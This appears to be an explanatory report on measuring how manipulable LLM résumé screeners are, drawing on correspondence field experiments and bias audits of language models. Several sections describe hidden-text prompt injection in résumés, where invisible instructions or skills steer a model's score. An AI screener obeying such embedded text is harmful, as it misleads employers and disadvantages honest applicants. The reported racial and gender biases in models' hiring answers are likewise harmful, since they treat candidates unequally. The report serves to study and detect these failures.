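# Auditing LLM hiring tools for manipulability with paired-application field experiments

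## How language models screen résumés and how applicants try to influence them

An LLM screener is a hiring tool that uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to score, rank or sort job applications. Employers usually run it inside or alongside an applicant tracking system (ATS), the software that receives, stores and parses applications and often filters them. The model works from text that applicants supply, so applicants can try to influence its score by changing that text. Some hide instructions to the model in the file, and others add skills in text hidden from human readers. Manipulability is the degree to which a screening outcome changes when someone adds or rewords text without changing the applicant's qualifications.

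Economists test how employers respond to a single feature of an application by sending matched fictitious applications to real vacancies and comparing the replies. They have used this method mostly to detect discrimination. Whether it could also measure manipulability without help from the employer or the software vendor depends a good deal on what happens to an application after the applicant uploads it.

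### From upload to shortlist

Ruth Carver, an invented applicant, has run payroll at a forty-person building firm for four years and is applying to be a payroll specialist at a freight company. The advertised qualifications are payroll experience, knowledge of tax rules in several states and a professional certificate. Carver has no certificate. She uploads her résumé as a two-page PDF.

Software first extracts plain text from the file, then parses that text into fields such as skills, employers, dates and education. Applicant tracking systems did this long before LLMs, but newer tools may use an LLM for part of it. Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov (2025), in *AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process*, built a system and tested it on 64 real applicants for a Python engineering job. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort application material according to a strict template, which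 shows what each candidate has sent and what is missing.

The software next compares the résumé with the job advertisement. According to Filatova and colleagues, early tracking systems searched for exact matches of required skills or job titles and scored applications by how often the terms appeared. If Carver writes that she "did the weekly wages", she gets no credit for "payroll processing" under such a system. Newer tools compare meanings. A model turns each phrase into a vector (a long list of numbers), and phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software then computes the cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b*, which is *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|). The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the phrases have little to do with each other. The vectors for Carver's phrase and "payroll processing" should point in similar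 directions.

An LLM can then judge the application as a whole. It receives the résumé or parsed profile and the job description, and returns a score, often with reasons. The system Filatova and colleagues built combines technical fit, "culture fit" and penalties for risk, using weights the employer sets. It ranks all the candidates and passes the top ten to a recruiter, with a report on where each candidate lost points. The recruiter checks the main claims and decides.

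With 64 applicants and a top-ten rule, the recruiter doesn't see 54 of the applications, so Carver's score matters only through its effect on her rank. Added text that lifts her from fortieth place to twenty-fifth changes nothing she could observe, while a much smaller lift from twelfth to ninth gets her application to the recruiter. Employers combine these stages in different ways, and some use only a keyword search.

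### Why a recruiter and a model can see different text

A PDF stores characters along with instructions for drawing them on the page. Extraction software collects the characters even if they are invisible on the page. The recruiter sees the page and the model receives the extracted text, so the model can receive text that the recruiter can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched nearly 200,000 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ and found deliberately hidden text in about 1% of them.

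One of their two detectors looks for this gap. It renders each page as an image, extracts the stored text from the same file, and uses a model that handles both images and text to search for passages that appear only in the extracted text. A mismatch does not by itself show intent, since some have innocent causes. Template leftovers, decorative lettering and watermark fragments from file conversion set off false alarms in their other detector, which checks the visual properties of the text.

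Whether an altered file works also depends on how the system extracts text. Filatova and colleagues process résumés with optical character recognition, which reads characters from an image of the page and so should miss most of what a human eye misses. An altered file that works on one employer's system may therefore do nothing on another's, and the applicant can't tell which kind of system an employer uses.

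The second weakness is that LLMs receive instructions and data together as text. In a screening tool, the prompt combines the employer's instruction to rate Carver against the job with Carver's résumé. The model will not necessarily treat the résumé only as material to assess, so a sentence in it worded as an instruction may change the rating. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Parsing offers some protection. A sentence addressed to the model doesn't fit in fields for skills or past employers, so the parser may drop it before scoring begins. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is one reason applicants who hide text mostly hide qualifications and seldom commands. This is a plausible guess about the applicants' motives.

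### The kinds of manipulation

*Instruction injection* is the use of text in an application to tell the model how to judge the applicant. Carver would be doing this if she hid a line telling the model to judge her favourably. It works only on an LLM, so it can take effect at scoring, or at parsing if an LLM does the parsing. A keyword filter would process the line as ordinary text.

*Data injection* means hiding skills, experience or job terms in a résumé to raise its match score, without including any instructions. Carver might hide a list of payroll programs or the advertisement's own requirements. The parser would file these under her skills, and they would carry over to every later stage that relies on the parsed profile. Data injection doesn't require a language model, and Zhang and colleagues found hidden professional content in résumés from as early as 2019, before LLM screening was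 common. They count both instruction injection and data injection as prompt injection, so their numbers are not directly comparable with those of researchers who reserve the term for commands.

*Keyword stuffing* is adding terms from the job advertisement to a résumé, visibly or invisibly, without having the relevant experience. Hidden stuffing is also data injection. Recruiters can see visible stuffing and may hold it against the applicant. Keyword stuffing mainly affects the matching stage, and it works most easily on filters that count how often terms appear.

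*AI rewriting* is the mildest of the four. The applicant has an LLM redraft the application without changing the facts or hiding anything. This could help at the matching stage, by bringing Carver's wording closer to the advertisement's, and at the scoring stage, if the screening model favours machine-written prose. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports such a preference, independent of the candidate's quality. The practice is already common. Civil Society (2026), a British news outlet for charities, reported on a June 2025 survey in which 64% of candidates for charity jobs had used AI to help with their applications. Most of them probably wanted a better cover letter and weren't thinking about automated screening.

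Hidden text has no direct effect at the last stage, human review, because the recruiter does not see it. Visible keyword stuffing and AI rewriting can still help or hurt an applicant at this stage, so their effects are harder to attribute to the software.

### Bias, lying and honest tailoring

Suppose the freight company's tool scores Carver's résumé twice, and the only change is a first name that suggests a different ethnic background. If the score changes, the tool has a demographic bias. A manipulability test instead varies text that an applicant can choose to add or reword. Both tests compare two versions of one application, but a tool could pass either one and fail the other.

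If Carver openly lists the certificate she does not have, she is lying, and the lie can mislead a recruiter as well as the model. The recruiter can ask to see the certificate, and some tools check claims themselves. The system that Filatova and colleagues built, for example, has a module that compares claims with public information. Data injection, by contrast, means giving the software text that is hidden from the recruiter, whether or not the text is true. It would still be data injection if Carver hid a list of skills she really has.

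Honest tailoring can raise a score by disclosing a new fact or by rewording one already in the résumé. Carver's first draft leaves out that the building firm had crews in three states. When she adds this, her score goes up, as it should, because the employer has learned something true and relevant. If she only replaces "did the weekly wages" with the advertisement's "payroll processing", the employer learns almost nothing, and a jump in the score reflects the tool's sensitivity to wording. That jump counts as manipulability under the definition above, even though Carver did nothing wrong, because the term describes the tool and not the applicant's conduct. The line between rewording a fact and disclosing one will often be hard to draw, and anyone who measures manipulability has to say where they drew it.

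### Paired applications and callbacks

A correspondence study is a field experiment that sends fictitious applications to real vacancies and compares employers' replies. Economists have run such studies for decades. In the version most relevant here, the researcher sends *paired applications*, which are alike except for the one feature being tested. Researchers usually measure *callbacks*, positive replies such as an invitation to interview. In a test of manipulation, the feature would be the added or reworded text, and the researcher would look for vacancies where only one version of Carver's application got a callback.

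A callback comes after extraction, matching, scoring and a recruiter's opinion. The researcher sees no score and usually cannot tell whether a model took part. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) faces this difficulty in comparing its own data, from a vendor whose algorithms assessed every applicant, with an earlier study that used constructed applicant profiles for entry-level jobs at large US employers. The employers in the earlier study probably differed in whether they used algorithmic screening, and those that did probably bought it from different vendors. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for studying manipulation than for studying discrimination, because a recruiter can discriminate without a model, but an instruction hidden from human eyes can raise callbacks only where an LLM receives it.

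### How many employers screen with AI

The best recent figure for AI use in recruiting comes from *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, a US association of human resources (HR) professionals. SHRM surveyed members of its research panel in December 2025 and found that 27% of respondents worked in organisations that used AI in recruiting, and 39% in organisations that used it anywhere in HR. The report gives the sample as 1,908 people in its main text and 1,722 in its description of the method. SHRM did not weight the answers, so the results are more representative of its panel than of American employers at large.

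The 27% figure is an upper limit for résumé screening by language models, because it also covers other recruiting tasks, such as scheduling interviews, and AI tools that contain no language model. An earlier SHRM survey, of 2,040 HR professionals in February 2025, allows a rough estimate of the share of organisations that screen résumés with AI. It reported that 43% used AI in HR, 51% used it for recruiting, and 44% used it to screen résumés. The 51% cannot be a share of all organisations, since it is larger than the 43% that used AI in HR. If each percentage is a share of the group before it, multiplying them gives about 10% of organisations screening résumés with AI in early 2025.

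Other polls found much higher rates. Resume.org, a résumé-building site, surveyed 1,399 US workers who knew their company's hiring practices in August 2025. According to HR Tech Feed's summary, 57% said their company used AI in hiring, and 79% of those companies used it to review résumés, which is about 45% of all respondents. Resume Genius polled 1,000 hiring managers for its 2026 report. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% said AI was used somewhere in hiring, and 35% named screening or ranking applications. Both companies serve job seekers who worry about getting past the software, which is a reason to prefer SHRM's numbers, although it does not make the companies' numbers wrong.

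Much of the spread in adoption estimates has more ordinary causes, such as whether firms are weighted by size. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared surveys of AI use for any purpose, not only hiring, and found estimates for late 2025 that ranged from 18% to 78%. The lower figure is the share of firms that use AI, while the higher one weights each firm by its number of employees and so approximates the share of workers whose employer has adopted AI. Weighting raises the estimate because firms with 250 or more employees, which adopt AI most, make up 0.9% of US firms but 56% of employment. Weighting also changes the result within a single survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used Census Bureau responses from about 117,000 businesses and found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment.

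The wording of survey questions also affects reported AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from AI use in "producing goods or services" to use in any business function, and reported use in manufacturing rose by 159%. Allen adds that senior managers may now feel some pressure to report using AI, which would inflate the results of surveys of executives.

An applicant's chance of encountering an AI tool depends more on where they apply than on the overall share of firms that have one. In SHRM's December survey, 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees used AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. If Carver's freight company is a national carrier, software may well rank her before anyone reads her résumé, but if it runs only a dozen trucks, the owner probably reads it personally.

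## Field experiments that send paired applications to employers

### How researchers run a correspondence study

A correspondence study starts with a list of real vacancies, and how researchers compile it determines which employers the results describe. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, started from the Fortune 500 and applied for entry-level jobs through the hiring websites of 108 employers.

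Researchers then write realistic résumés for fictitious applicants. Bertrand and Mullainathan took résumés that job seekers had posted online, removed the names and contact details, and replaced the schools and former employers with ones in the other city in the study. Kline and colleagues gave each applicant a high school near the job, two or three relevant earlier jobs with nearby employers, and a page layout from a database of templates.

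The researchers then assign the tested feature at random. Both teams signalled race through names. Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth records to pick names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped a few names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not perceive as Black. A researcher who tests text instead of names has a similar problem, because a change can't affect the reply if neither the employer's staff nor its software detects it.

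Employers would soon notice two identical résumés with different names, so researchers usually vary the layout, schools and work history within a pair as well. They assign these details at random, so the details favour neither name over many pairs, but they may favour one applicant within any single pair. One employer's choice between two applications therefore proves little. Researchers also space out the applications to avoid detection. Kline and colleagues sent each vacancy four pairs, generally a day or two apart.

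Researchers record callbacks by monitoring the phone numbers and email addresses on the résumés. Kline and colleagues counted any attempt by an employer to contact the applicant within 30 days.

The last step is to compare callback rates. Suppose a researcher sends *n* pairs. In *b* of them only the first version gets a callback, and in *c* of them only the second does. The difference between the two callback rates is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Only discordant pairs, in which exactly one version gets a callback, contribute to the difference, because the other pairs cancel out. If *n* is 1,000, *b* is 60 and *c* is 40, the difference is 2 percentage points.

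### Racial gaps at American employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to more than 1,300 advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs. Each advertisement usually got two stronger résumés and two weaker ones, with a Black-sounding name on one of each. Applicants with white-sounding names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, compared with about 15 for applicants with Black-sounding names. The callback rate for white-sounding names was therefore 50% higher, a difference of roughly 3 percentage points. A white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. A stronger résumé brought applicants with white-sounding names nearly 30% more callbacks but helped those with Black-sounding names less.

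Kline and colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs between late 2019 and spring 2021, aiming for 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other résumé details, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17.

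This gap is only 9% in relative terms, compared with 50% in the earlier study, but the two gaps are fairly close in percentage points. Much of the relative difference comes from the overall contact rate, which was nearly three times as high in the later experiment. Kline and colleagues also suggest that very large employers may discriminate less than others.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), who ran paired résumés through language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, report a smaller racial gap for Kline and colleagues' experiment, 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The main text of the original article contains no such estimate. Its overall averages run from about 1.9 to 2.2 points, depending on which companies are included and how they are weighted. Adjusting for employer and occupation should hardly matter, since nearly every vacancy received equal numbers of Black and white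 names. The 1.6 may come from a table in which Kline and colleagues estimate the effects of other résumé details separately by race. In that table, 1.6 points is the gap for a baseline applicant, roughly a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, clubs or pronouns. Because that figure describes only one kind of applicant, 2.1 is the better figure for the experiment as a whole.

Callback gaps also vary widely between companies. Kline and colleagues estimate that the true racial gap has a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across companies, and that the fifth of companies with the largest gaps account for 46% of the callbacks Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was almost zero because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

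The experiment also offers a little evidence about screening software. Of the 108 companies, 83 hosted their hiring websites with an outside vendor, and such vendors often advertise automated screening. Racial gaps varied much less between vendors (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) than between companies. Kline and colleagues conclude that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminate more than others. They put the vendors' share of the variation at 0.1%, but this seems to be a misplaced decimal point. The standard deviations in their tables imply about 10%, still a small share. They sent these applications before ChatGPT existed, so the result is weak evidence about LLM screeners.

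### Changing the content of the résumé

A test of manipulation would have to randomise what a résumé contains, which researchers can do in the same way as they randomise the name. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) randomised both in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*. In 2016 and 2017, they sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements from 4,969 firms, four to each advertisement. All the applicants were new college graduates looking for jobs in fields such as banking, insurance, marketing and customer service. The researchers did not fix the mix of names at each vacancy, so some employers received no application with a Black name and others received several.

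About 15% of applications got a callback. The rate for Black men was 2.1 percentage points below that for white men, and the rate for Black women was 1.4 points below. The gap for Black men was 5.1 points in management jobs and 1.7 in office and administrative work. Braun and colleagues argue that gaps widen where employers rely on subjective judgment.

The effects of credentials were modest. An internship in sales or client work raised the callback rate by 1.1 points, a combination of programming and data analysis skills by 1.0, and study abroad by 0.8. Grades, a quantitative internship and a minor in mathematics made no detectable difference. These results for openly stated credentials are a useful benchmark for claims about what added text can do, although hidden text that influences a model need not have an effect of similar size.

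Braun and colleagues skipped advertisements that required a company's own application form. This probably left out many employers that use software for the first round of screening. Kline and colleagues applied only through company websites, so their sample is closer to the one a study of screening software would need.

Danilov, Firpo and Niemann (2024), in *Do AI skills improve employment chances?*, varied only the content. Between March and November 2021 they applied to 1,185 entry-level vacancies in the UK, in finance, human resources, marketing, IT, engineering and logistics. Half of the résumés mentioned AI skills in places including the personal statement, the list of skills and the work history. Employers invited 8.8% of the applicants with AI skills to an interview, compared with 7.3% of the others. The rates for all positive replies were 16.2% and 13.4%. Neither difference is statistically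 significant.

The experiment by Danilov and colleagues is weak evidence that AI skills have no effect. They sent only one résumé to each company, so they had no pairs and had to compare replies from different vacancies. By their own calculation, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 4.2 points for interview invitations or 5.6 points for all positive replies. They could easily have missed an effect as large as the racial gap in the American experiment, let alone one as small as the credential effects Braun and colleagues measured.

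The results also varied by field. AI skills raised the rate of positive replies from 12% to 24% in marketing and from 8% to 20% in engineering. In IT, the rate was 13% with AI skills and 20% without. The researchers made twelve such comparisons, across six fields and two definitions of a callback, so one or two significant results could be due to chance.

To check whether recruiters had overlooked the added text, Danilov and colleagues showed both versions to 771 people with hiring experience, and 95% could say afterwards which one mentioned AI. But a busy recruiter probably reads less carefully than someone taking a survey about résumés. The field experiment does not test manipulability, because the added text claimed new qualifications.

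### What a callback gap identifies

Because researchers randomly assign the tested feature, the callback gap estimates the feature's average causal effect on the chance of a callback. The estimate applies to résumés like the ones they sent and vacancies like the ones they sampled. The effect may differ for other applicants and jobs, as it did for management jobs in the 2016–17 audit.

The gap does not reveal the employer's motive. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which the employer dislikes dealing with a group, from statistical discrimination, in which the employer uses group membership to guess at productivity. Both lower callbacks, and Kline and colleagues note that US law generally prohibits both. Researchers also cannot be certain what a name conveys, because it might suggest things other than race, such as social class. Kline and colleagues checked for this by comparing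 first names within each combination of race and sex, and found no significant differences in contact rates.

A callback is also only the first stage of hiring, and an applicant who misses one loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. But Braun and colleagues cite research that found larger gaps between majority and minority applicants at the offer stage than at the callback stage. A callback gap could therefore overstate or understate the gap in hiring.

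Researchers can compare gaps across employers for clues about which part of the hiring process produced them. Kline and colleagues found that companies that made their callbacks from fewer phone numbers, a sign of centralised hiring, had smaller racial gaps. They suspect that central rules leave less room for individual bias. This is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned companies to centralise their hiring. Comparing employers with and without an LLM screener would have the same limitation.

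### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

Before researchers relied on résumés, they often ran audit studies by sending trained pairs of Black and white testers to interviews. In the early 1990s the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman criticised these studies, arguing, among other things, that no amount of training could make two people alike in everything an employer might notice. Bertrand and Mullainathan present written applications as a way around this problem, since the same résumé can carry either name.

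Another part of the objection applies to written applications too. An employer may believe that two groups are equally productive on average but that one varies more in qualities a résumé does not show. Let *x* be the quality visible on the résumé and *c* the standard an applicant must meet. If the unseen part of quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chance that the applicant meets the standard is Φ((*x* − *c*)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose this is also the chance of a callback, and σ is 1 for one group and 1.25 for the other.

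If the résumés fall one unit short of the standard, the first group gets callbacks 16% of the time and the second 21%. If they exceed it by one unit, the rates are 84% and 79%. A correspondence study would find a five-point gap in either direction, depending on how good its résumés were, even though the employer rates the two groups equally on average. Qualities not shown on the résumé vary more in the second group, so its applicants are more likely to meet the standard despite a weak résumé and more likely to miss it despite a strong one.

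David Neumark proposed a solution in 2012 for experiments that also vary the quality of the résumés. In this model, an extra credential shifts (*x* − *c*)/σ by less when σ is larger. If employers value a credential equally whoever holds it, the ratio of its effects in the two groups gives the ratio of their σ's. The researcher can then separate a difference in average treatment from a difference in spread. The assumption of equal value may be false if employers discriminate. An experiment with several credentials can partly check it, because each credential should give the same ratio.

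Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés helped Black applicants less than white applicants, which on this model would point to a larger σ for Black applicants. Callback rates were well below half, so a larger σ should have raised Black callbacks. The true bias against Black applicants would then be greater than the measured gap. Many researchers do not try to separate the two kinds of discrimination. Braun and colleagues, for instance, say that their estimates combine both.

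The objection is much weaker when the tested feature is hidden text. Suppose a researcher sends two versions of Carver's application, one of which contains text that no recruiter can see. The recruiter has no reason to form different beliefs about the two applicants, and the researcher wants to measure whatever effect the text has on the software. The researcher doesn't also have to work out whether two groups of people really differ.

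Visible text is less simple because recruiters can draw conclusions from it. Danilov and colleagues surveyed hiring professionals, who took AI skills as a sign of stronger digital and cognitive skills but weaker social skills. Keyword stuffing or AI rewriting might likewise change what recruiters believe about an applicant, or how confident they are in that belief. The callback gap would still validly estimate the text's total effect, but part of that effect would come from the recruiter's judgment rather than the software.

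If applications must score above a threshold to advance, text that made an LLM's scores more erratic without raising them on average would help weak applications and hurt strong ones. A researcher who sent only weak applications could mistake this effect for successful manipulation.

### Detecting discrimination at a single employer

A regulator may care less about the average gap than about which employers are responsible for it. In *Reasonable Doubt* (2021), Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters develop methods for detecting discrimination at individual jobs. This is difficult because a handful of applications to one vacancy can produce suspicious results by chance.

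Suppose every job replied to 24% of applications at random, regardless of the name. If each job received four applications with white names and four with Black names, about 0.1% of jobs would contact all four white applicants and none of the Black ones. In an experiment with 11,000 jobs, about 12 would show this pattern by chance. How strongly the pattern suggests discrimination at any one job therefore depends on how many jobs show it. If 12 do, chance is a sufficient explanation, but if 100 do, most of them probably discriminate. Kline and Walters use callback patterns across the whole experiment in this way to interpret the callbacks at a single job.

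A reanalysis of earlier experiments showed that discrimination varied greatly between jobs. In data from Mexico, some jobs discriminated against women and others against men. The reanalysis also showed that an experiment with few applications per job can only set limits on the share of jobs that discriminate, because slight bias at many jobs and severe bias at a few can produce similar data.

Kline and colleagues later calculated a lower limit on the share of jobs that discriminate. If the average gap across jobs is μ and the standard deviation of the true gaps is *s*, the share is at least μ²/(μ² + *s*²). In their experiment μ was 2.0 points and *s* was 7.3, which gives a lower limit of about 7%, though the true share could be much higher.

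Evidence about a whole company is easier to gather, because researchers can combine results from many of its vacancies. Kline and colleagues aimed for 1,000 applications per company and tested each company for bias against Black applicants. Of the 108 companies, 31 had *p*-values below 0.05, compared with about five expected by chance alone. To limit false accusations, they controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the companies they flagged. They estimated that at most 39% of the companies were unbiased. With a *p*-value cutoff of about 0.026, they would expect to flag 108 × 0.39 × 0.026 companies by chance, or about one. They flagged 23, so at least 22 of those should be real cases.

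These 23 companies accounted for nearly 40% of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. The same data and standard identified only one company that discriminated by sex, partly because most companies had little or no gap, so a suspicious result was more likely to be due to chance. Employers with manipulable screening could be hard to identify for the same reason, since many employers don't screen with a language model.

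## Paired résumés tested on language models for racial and gender bias

Researchers can avoid this problem by sending paired résumés to a language model instead of to an employer. They then know that a model made every decision, and they see its answer directly instead of waiting for a callback.

### Fourteen models and a yes-or-no question

Gao and colleagues modelled their test of 14 language models on the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. They took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US, matched to the same mix of Fortune 500 firms, and created four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, which came from the lists of distinctively Black and white names in earlier field experiments. The models judged one candidate at a time, so they could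 not detect the duplicates.

The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only yes or no on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time, so the same input should always give the same answer. The prompt included the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date, but no duties or requirements. For Carver's application, a prompt like this would show that a freight company wanted a payroll specialist, but not that the job called for a certificate.

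To test for gender bias, the researchers compared male and female names within each race, which doubled the number of pairs to 48,048. They report gender results for 13 of the models.

The table gives Gao and colleagues' results, with gaps in percentage points. A positive gap favours white or male candidates, and a negative gap favours Black or female ones. The second and third columns describe the race test. "n.s." marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

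| Model | Yes answers | Discordant pairs | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 5.8% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | 9.5% | −0.35 (n.s.) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 3.8% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 15.2% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 4.1% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 3.7% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 8.1% | −0.37 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
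| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | 11.7% | −0.16 (n.s.) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 9.2% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | 6.9% | −0.40 | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | 5.6% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 7.4% | −0.14 (n.s.) | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | 2.3% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 5.9% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, favoured white names by 2.1 points, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap. For two of the nine, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, the gap is no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points. Ten later models favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points, and two showed no significant gap.

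The racial gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's answers matches the gap among real employers partly because both are measured in percentage points. Employers in the field experiment contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo answered yes to 91%. Its two-point gap means it rejected about 10% of Black candidates and 8% of white ones.

### How much of the reversal depends on one model

Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between the 2023 models and those from 2024 and later. They suspect that the reversal came from post-training, in which developers further train a text-predicting model to follow instructions and meet human preferences. But GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the panel, and it is also the most lenient, so it differs from the other models in more than age.

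*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite result for GPT-3.5. The researchers took real applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application by changing names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, then asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 rated women above men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The other seven models, several of which also date from 2023, generally favored the same groups, although the gaps were smaller in the two made by Mistral.

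The two teams gave GPT-3.5 different tasks. Gaebler and colleagues supplied the job requirements and a transcript of each applicant's interview, and asked for a written summary before the score. The pattern held when they dropped the transcript and when they dropped the summary. Gao and colleagues supplied no requirements and asked for a one-word answer. Their result for GPT-3.5-turbo may therefore reflect the prompt, the jobs or the model version as much as the year.

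Gao and colleagues also turned off the reasoning that models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family can write out before they answer. Employers may well leave it on, which could shrink the gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) reran part of their hiring test on two models with reasoning turned on. A small advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale. They call this rerun exploratory.

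Gao and colleagues also report that the racial and gender gaps are correlated across models, which they take as a sign of a common cause in post-training. The correlation calculated from the table is about 0.3, and it falls to roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no significant racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap and a modest gender gap. There is still good support for the narrower finding that, given this prompt, most of the newer models slightly favoured Black and female names.

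### Why earlier tests disagree

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) reported a strong preference for white names. They used three embedding models, which turn text into vectors, to rank more than 500 real résumés by their cosine similarity to real job descriptions. This corresponds to the matching stage of a screening system, rather than to asking a chatbot for a decision. They put a name at the top of each résumé and checked whose résumés ranked in the top 10%. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. In comparisons of men only, white names did better in every test.

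The result depended on which names Wilson and Caliskan used. In the main test, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to mirror the relative size of the two populations. When they switched to white names that were about as common as the Black ones, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to check what race people perceived in a name, and anyone testing a model apparently has to check the name's frequency as well.

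*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* (An, Acquaye and colleagues, 2024) studied hiring emails written by a model. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, but the pattern was idiosyncratic and changed with the prompt. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment on several models that found higher scores for female names but lower scores for Black men's names.

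Post-training probably explains part of the disagreement. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten post-trained models with their base models. Post-training made the advantages of female and Black candidates each about five times as large, and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across 20 post-trained models, the odds of selection were 13% higher for women than for otherwise identical men, 8% higher for Black candidates than for white ones, and 6% lower for disabled candidates. With 8% higher odds, a Black candidate would be chosen over an equally qualified white candidate about 52% of the time.

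Embedding models like the ones Wilson and Caliskan used get a different kind of further training, meant to improve search and classification. That might explain why they lacked the preference for Black names, but not why they preferred white ones, because the raw models that Wang and colleagues tested also leaned slightly towards Black candidates.

Wang and colleagues also used a different cue. They stated each candidate's race, gender and disability status explicitly on the résumé, and they made the model choose between two candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran cite evidence that models respond more favorably to an explicit label than to an indirect signal of the same group. They also point out that the published studies differ in their models, résumés, cues and measures. Comparing the studies therefore can't show which difference changed the sign of the measured bias.

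### Random flips, ties and the order of candidates

Changing a name altered the models' answers much more often than the racial gaps suggest. GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 11.7% of pairs, with only the white candidate getting a yes in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421. Yes answers were so rare that these pairs made up about three in five of those in which at least one candidate got a yes. Race had little effect on this model's answers, but something else about the name, or chance, often decided the outcome.

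Gao and colleagues do not report sending the same candidate twice, which would have separated the effect of a name from random variation in the model's answers. Even at temperature zero, the companies that host the models do not always return identical answers to identical requests. GPT-oss-120b answered yes to 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used similar candidates and the same advertisements. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is many times larger than any racial or gender gap they measured.

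A test of manipulation would face the same difficulty. If a trivial change to a résumé can reverse one answer in ten, some altered résumés will do better by chance, so researchers have to subtract the number that do worse from the number that do better.

Results can also depend on whether the model may call two candidates equal. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 20 nameless résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and varied only a closing section on activities and interests, which hinted at one of five ethnic or cultural backgrounds. When nine models had to pick a winner from each pair, the selection rate for minority candidates appeared to be 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates. When ties were allowed, seven of the models called at least 94% of the pairs equal, and the apparent discrimination disappeared. Scores for individual résumés agreed with this second result,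 with any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates smaller than 0.13 points out of 100.

When ties were forbidden, the models mostly chose whichever résumé came first. They also preferred a résumé with the closing section to the same résumé without it. The version with no ethnic hints did best, winning about 65% of its comparisons. Because a few lines of harmless text can be enough to win a forced choice, anyone testing added keywords or instructions would need a comparison résumé with neutral text of similar length. Otherwise, they might mistake this preference for successful manipulation.

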